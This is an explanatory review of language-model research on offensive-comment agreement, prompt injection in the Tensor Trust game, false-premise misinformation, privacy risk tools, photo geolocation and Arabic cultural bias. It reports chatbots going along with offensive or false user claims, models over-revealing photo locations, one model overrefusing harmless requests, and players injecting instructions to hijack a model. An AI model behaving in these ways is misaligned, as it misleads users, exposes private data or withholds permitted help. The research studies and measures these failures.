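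People agreed with 42% of offensive comments but 13% of safe ones. The two models agreed less often overall, but both were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. The exact figures are uncertain because workers often disagreed about whether a reply expressed agreement, and the team counted a reply as agreeing if as few as two of the five workers thought so. However, an automatic analysis of five million other threads found a similar pattern, with users about three times as likely to agree with offensive comments. The team's explanation about who replies is a hypothesis that it did not test.

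DialoGPT's developers had removed threads with offensive phrases from its training data, but 179 of its 2,000 replies were still offensive, compared with 389 from GPT-3. Only 3% of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 40% of GPT-3's.

The team then tried to change DialoGPT's behaviour. They used their labels to train classifiers, ran these over millions of Reddit threads, and fine-tuned DialoGPT only on replies that the classifiers rated as safe and neutral. In another version, they marked each training reply with tags for offensiveness and agreement, and asked for a safe and neutral reply when using the model. Two annotators judged the results on 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment, along with replies from Facebook's Blender chatbot, which had extra training on polite conversations:

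| Model | Agreed | Offensive | Plausible reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 21.2% | 26.0% | 65.2% |
| Fine-tuned on safe, neutral replies | 17.2% | 18.4% | 77.2% |
| Trained with tags | 21.6% | 22.8% | 84.0% |
| Blender | 26.0% | 13.6% | 91.2% |

Fine-tuning on safe and neutral replies worked best. The resulting model agreed 19% less often than the original and gave 29% fewer offensive replies, but the drop in agreement was ten replies out of 250, which could be chance. Blender was the least offensive of the four but agreed the most, often with openings like "I know right?". Training a chatbot to be pleasant can apparently make it more willing to go along with whatever the user writes.

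### Prompt injection

Later models were built to follow instructions, which created another risk, prompt injection. An outsider writes text that makes a model follow the outsider's instructions instead of those of the person who deployed it. Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) studied the problem in *Tensor Trust* through an online game in which players wrote instructions to protect a simulated account and other players tried to get the model to let them in. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, led the project, and Ritter and his student Ethan Mendes were among the 12 authors.

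The first public version of the data had more than 126,000 attacks and 46,000 defences. The game ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, but many of the attacks also worked on other models of the time, and some of the players' strategies worked on real applications. The team used the data to make two tests of how well models resist such attacks. As in Ritter's early work on Twitter, the data came from many people writing for their own reasons, in this case to win a game.

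*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to automate red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

### Questions with false assumptions

Ritter's group returned to the problem of models agreeing too much when it created EchoMist, a test of how models respond to misinformation that a user takes for granted. *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how far to live from a 5G tower to avoid its radiation. The question is based on the false belief that the towers emit harmful radiation, and a model that recommends a distance confirms that belief.

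The team looked for false claims that were harmful and widespread. They spent more than 180 hours reading 26,000 conversations between people and chatbots, and traced claims from the fact-checking site Snopes back to posts on social media. This gave them 216 false claims and 531 real messages. GPT-4 then wrote 2,160 more questions from the same claims, and the team checked these questions by hand. Altogether, 2,085 of the questions assumed a false claim was true, and the other 606 asked whether a claim was true.

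They tested 15 models, none newer than early 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, itself one of the models tested, graded each answer from 1, for accepting or ignoring the false claim, to 5, for correcting it fully. Its grades closely matched those of two human raters on a sample of 70 questions (a correlation of 0.92). OpenAI's o1 did best but got the lowest grade on 25.8% of the questions with hidden assumptions, compared with 37.3% for GPT-4 and 57% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. All the models did much better when the question asked directly whether the claim was true.

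Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. Llama 3.1 70B was right 81.8% of the time on multiple-choice questions about whether claims were true, so it often had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it. Knowledge still helped, since most models got the lowest grade more than 70% of the time on false claims that first appeared in 2025, mostly after their training data ended. Models did worst on questions that presupposed a claim without stating it, accepting the claim in about 60% of cases. Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose training included questions with false premises, corrected false claims more often than Llama did.

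The team tried two remedies. With Self-Alert, the model checks whether a question contains misinformation and, if it does, gets a warning before answering. The search method splits the question into separate claims, searches Google for each, and gives the model a summary of the results. GPT-4's results improved by 13.4% with Self-Alert and by 15.7% with search. Because a model could do well on such a test by disputing everything, the team also tried questions with true assumptions, and performance remained reasonable. Search helped weaker models more than Self-Alert did. For GPT-4, search was less effective than Self-Alert at preventing the worst answers, possibly because some search results were irrelevant or conflicted with what the model had already learned. With either remedy, more than half of the answers still got one of the two lowest grades.

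## Privacy risks and cultural bias in language models

### Personal details in posts

In 2014, Ritter, Li and Hovy published a method that could build profiles of Twitter users from their posts. Ten years later, Ritter helped make a tool that shows people what their own posts reveal. Dou, Krsek and colleagues (2024) studied self-disclosure, the personal information that people reveal about themselves in their posts, in *Reducing Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures with Language Models*. People often have good reasons to share such details, such as getting advice or support. But the details can help others identify or harass them, and Ritter said in Georgia Tech's *New Large-Language Model Can Protect Social Media Users' Privacy* that scammers could use them to write more convincing phishing messages.

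Earlier tools mostly flagged whole sentences or posts, or looked for only one kind of disclosure, such as health problems. The team wanted to highlight the exact words of each disclosure. They sampled 10,000 Reddit posts and found 2,415 that contained disclosures. They hired seven annotators, who marked about 4,800 passages and sorted them into 19 categories. Thirteen are attributes, such as age, location and sexual orientation, and six are experiences, such as health, education and finances.

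The team used the labels to fine-tune two small language models. The better one had an average F1 of 0.657, compared with 0.577 for GPT-4 Turbo with only a prompt. The score is a "partial-span" F1, which allows small errors in where a passage begins and ends. The overlap must be more than half of the longer passage, so if an annotator marked "I live in the UK", a model's "live in the UK" would count as correct, but "UK" alone would not.

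The researchers then interviewed 21 Reddit users for about two hours each. Each user brought a post that had worried them, wrote another that they would hesitate to publish, and looked at what the tool highlighted in both. The researchers counted 82% of the users as positive about the tool. This total combines the 62% who wanted to use it on their own posts, the 10% who would only recommend it to others, and the 10% who might use it if they disclosed more or if the tool improved. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small and the users may have been polite to the researchers.

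Four of the users found the tool oversensitive, and five wanted it to consider the norms of each forum, since people on a diabetes forum expect others to mention their diabetes. Some wanted it to explain why a passage was risky, and some wanted it to allow for false details that people include to protect themselves. The team had chosen to highlight every disclosure and leave the decision to the user. Ritter likewise told Georgia Tech that posting is "a personal decision" in which people have to weigh the benefits of sharing against the risks.

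About a quarter of the users asked for help with rewording, so the team trained a model to suggest three vaguer versions of a passage, such as "I'm a teenage girl" for "Im 16F". Human judges gave the suggestions 4.0 out of 5 for preserving the meaning and 3.2 for removing detail. Another model rated how much each detail mattered to the post, to help users decide what to change. Its 80% accuracy overstates how well it performed, because an answer counted as correct if it matched any of three annotators, who each chose from three ratings. In the 11% of cases where all three annotators disagreed, any answer counted as correct.

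Ritter also wanted such tools to run entirely on the user's computer. Otherwise people would have to send private drafts to another company to find out whether they were safe to post.

### How many people fit the description

The 2024 tool highlighted disclosures but did not estimate how easily they could identify someone. Xu told Georgia Tech that people needed something like a password-strength meter. In *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025) tried to provide one with BRANCH, a method that estimates a text's k-value, the number of people in a population who match everything the text reveals about its author. The idea comes from databases, whose owners may blur records until each one looks the same as at least k − 1 others. The author of a Reddit post has no such database, so BRANCH relies on what a language model has learned about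 population statistics.

For a population of n people and disclosures X1, X2, X3 and so on,

k = n × P(X1) × P(X2 | X1) × P(X3 | X1, X2) × ...

Each factor is the share of people with one characteristic among those who have the earlier ones. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that someone lives in a town of 100,000, works in tech, owns a home and has a child in daycare. If 5% of residents work in tech, 60% of those own their homes, and 10% of those homeowners have a child in daycare, then

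k = 100,000 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 300

The 60% has to be the homeownership rate among tech workers. If only 40% of all residents own their homes, a program that used the general rate would get 200.

BRANCH first has a language model order the disclosures so that the statistics are easy to find. The share of women among tech workers, for instance, is easier to find than the share of tech workers among women. The model then drops conditions that make little difference, turns each remaining factor into a question and estimates the answer. If it has little confidence in an answer, it simplifies the question. Finally, a short program does the arithmetic.

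To test the method, annotators worked out k by hand for 220 Reddit posts and ChatGPT conversations, 50 of them synthetic. An estimate counted as right if it was within a factor of five of the annotators' value. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, BRANCH was right 72.61% of the time, against 59.13% for the same model with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. The gap was wider for texts with at least four disclosures (74% against 55%). Chain-of-thought prompting often treated related facts as independent. For an autistic person with social anxiety, it used the general rate of social anxiety, 10%, although the rate among autistic people is about 50%.

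Greatly overestimating k is the most dangerous mistake because it makes a revealing post look safe. BRANCH did this in about 12% of cases and chain-of-thought in 28%. In one case, chain-of-thought estimated k at 2.5 million when the annotators' answer was 1.

The test was easier than real use because the researchers gave every model the correct list of disclosures. A working tool would have to find them first and would miss some. Users also need a careful explanation of the k-value. A value of 1 means that someone who already knew all those facts about the author, such as a close friend, could recognise the author, not that any stranger could.

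### Locating photographs

Photographs can reveal personal information that their owners never stated. Mendes, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models*, found that ordinary vision-language models were already very good at working out where someone took a photo. They created GPTGeoChat, a benchmark built on 1,000 images, to test whether models could keep conversations about a photo's location within a limit. An administrator sets the limit in advance, for example by allowing the country or city but nothing more exact. In their tests, models seemed to need labelled training examples to enforce limits on finer details, such as the name of a restaurant.

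A fixed limit may suit a company with clear privacy rules, but it applies equally to a holiday photo of a famous landmark and a photo of protesters. The group's next benchmark, VLM-GeoPrivacy, used Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow according to the norms of its context. Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, chose 1,200 images from public collections, most of them showing people, and had annotators answer seven questions about each. Six were about the context, such as whether the place was distinctive, whether a face was visible and whether the photographer seemed to want to share the location. The seventh was about how much a model should reveal: the exact place, only the country or city, or neither. Under the guidelines, which drew partly on privacy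 law, annotators were to choose "neither" for images of politically sensitive events, illegal acts and children.

The team tested 14 models. When they simply asked where someone had taken the photo, the best model, OpenAI's o3, matched the annotators' level of detail for 49.7% of images. Random choice would match a third. GPT-5 revealed too much 47.6% of the time. These are results for some of the models:

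| Model | Revealed too much | Revealed too little | Located the photo to within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.6% | 7.1% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.6% | 6.9% | 23.9% |
| o3 | 38.9% | 11.4% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% | 39.2% | 10.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4 matched the annotators almost as often as o3, but it mostly erred by refusing to give locations that the annotators thought harmless. When the team asked o3 for the country first and then for more and more detail, it gave exact locations for 97% of the images whose owners had apparently not meant to share the location, up from 35%.

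GPT-5 scored 64.7% when it picked the level of detail from three options and 45.3% when it wrote a free answer. EchoMist had found a similar gap between what models know about false claims and how they respond to them. The GPT-5 gap is harder to interpret because the multiple-choice prompt also contained a summary of the annotators' guidelines.

All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for models used in late 2026. The benchmark also relies on a few trained annotators to represent society's norms. Two of them agreed closely on a sample of 200 images, but they had learned the same guidelines and had to guess what the photographers wanted. People elsewhere might expect more or less privacy at a protest, for example. *GeoRC* (2026) is a related benchmark that covers the chains of reasoning models use to work out where an image was taken.

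### Steering a model towards the right level of detail

Ritter and Mendes also co-authored *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026), a study led by researchers at Duke University. The study examined models' hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes internally as it works. In four small open models, the researchers could predict the right level of detail from the hidden state just before the answer began, and these predictions were more accurate than the models' answers.

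Their method gives each request a score

u = (h − h_avg) · a

Here h is the hidden state, h_avg is its average over a set of sample images, and a is the direction in which hidden states tend to change as images become more private. If u is above one threshold, the program adds numbers to the hidden states that push the answer towards less detail. If u is below another, it pushes towards more detail, and in between it does nothing. The team compared this with fine-tuning on a test set of 243 images from VLM-GeoPrivacy:

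| Model | Right level of detail, unchanged | With steering | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.9% | 54.1% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 47.3% | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 38.7% | 54.3% | 60.5% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 33.0% | 54.1% | 48.6% |

Steering improved all four models but beat fine-tuning on only two. But it usually does little harm to other abilities. On a general test of questions about images, InstructBLIP scored 75% with steering and 44% after fine-tuning. The steered models still chose the wrong level for more than 40% of images. Giving the program the correct level in advance raised accuracy only to 65–74%, so some errors occurred because steering did not affect the models as intended.

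A model's provider has to do the steering, but Ritter has also worked on protections for the person who posts the photo, and he won a Google Academic Research Award for this in 2025. According to Georgia Tech's *Researchers Look to Maker Safer AI Through Google Awards*, he plans AI agents that check the text and images in a post, point out risks and suggest safer alternatives. "People post photos without realizing how easily they can be geolocated," he said, giving the example of a selfie near home with a street sign in the background. He wanted people to keep control of their privacy without limits on their freedom of expression.

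### Arab and Western culture in Arabic prompts

Ritter and Xu's groups have also studied whether models meet the expectations of people outside the West. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at ACL in 2024, takes its title from one such failure, in which models suggested alcohol when an Arabic sentence mentioned going for a drink after Islamic prayer.

The team built CAMeL, a collection of 20,368 Arab and Western names, foods, drinks, clothes, cities, authors, places of worship and sports clubs. They paired these with 628 Arabic prompts, made from real tweets by blanking out the item each one mentioned. In 250 prompts the context is clearly Arab, as in a tweet about the writer's Arab cooking. The other 378 suit either culture.

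For a prompt t, the team compared each of N Arab items a_i with each of M Western items b_j. The cultural bias score is the share of pairs in which the model thinks the Western item more likely:

CBS = (1/NM) Σ_i Σ_j 1[P(b_j|t) > P(a_i|t)]

The term 1[...] equals one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. If a model gives two Arab dishes probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and two Western dishes 0.2 and 0.05, the Western dish is more probable in one of the four Arab-Western pairs, so the score is 25%.

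In a clearly Arab context, the score should be close to zero. The models averaged roughly 40% to 60%, about the same as on the neutral prompts. Naous and colleagues described this as a preference for Western items, but a model that could not tell the two cultures apart would score about 50%. The results are therefore better evidence that models ignored the context than that they strongly favoured the West. Even models trained only on Arabic had high scores. Adding a few Arab examples to the prompt helped most models, while adding the label "Arab" had little effect.

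The study covered 16 models, all now old, and used different tests for different kinds of model. In stories about invented characters, models used "poor" more often for people with Arab names and "wealthy" more often for people with Western names. Most models were also better at named entity recognition, the subject of Ritter's 2011 work on tweets, when the names were Western. The gap was about 5 F1 points for people and up to 20 for places. In sentiment tests, nearly all models wrongly marked more sentences as negative when they contained Arab items.

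To look for a cause, the team trained a simple language model, based on counts of four-word sequences, on each of six collections of Arabic text. The model trained on Arabic Wikipedia had the most Western bias, followed by those trained on international news and on general web pages. Those trained on local news and tweets had the least. Developers often treat Wikipedia as high-quality training data, but many of its Arabic articles are about Western subjects. The result suggests where the bias comes from but does not prove it, since the team did not train large models on each collection to compare them.

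CAMeL also reduces culture to a list of things. A model could name the right dish and still be wrong about how a guest should behave at dinner. CAMeL treats "Arab" and "Western" as single cultures, although food and clothing differ a great deal within each.

### CARE: training on native speakers' preferences

In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) tried to improve models' knowledge of culture beyond names and objects. Three of the seven authors worked at Sony, one of Ritter's funders. The team collected 3,490 questions on Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, including social norms and everyday facts that locals take for granted. To find these, native speakers studying abroad searched social media for phrases such as "culture shock". Native speakers then rated 31,700 answers, mostly from nine language models, on a scale from 1 to 10.

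The team used the best and worst answers to each question to train four smaller models to prefer answers like the best one. GPT-4o graded the results, and its grades correlated closely with native speakers' (0.93):

| Model | Chinese, before and after | Arab, before and after | Japanese, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.28, 7.61 | 4.61, 5.06 | 3.78, 3.97 |
| Gemma2-9B | 6.49, 6.89 | 5.33, 5.84 | 5.09, 5.28 |
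| Llama3.1-8B | 3.78, 4.88 | 3.30, 3.86 | 2.63, 3.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53, 3.61 | 2.11, 2.38 | 2.34, 2.35 |

Every average rose, by up to 29%, but many of the gains were small. Guo and colleagues concluded that the training mainly helps models that already have some knowledge of a culture. Mistral started with low scores, and its results mostly fit this conclusion, but Llama also started low and gained the most.

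An experiment with Japanese is better evidence that models need the knowledge first. It used versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral with extra pre-training on Japanese text, which had raised their scores by one to three points. CARE added only 0.2 to 0.4 more. This also fits the suspicion raised in CAMeL that much of the problem lies in the training data.

As with the photographs, the evaluation relied on a few people's judgment. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese speakers prepared the questions and rated the answers. Others checked a sample and largely agreed, but only one of them was Arab, so three people in total represented the Arab world.
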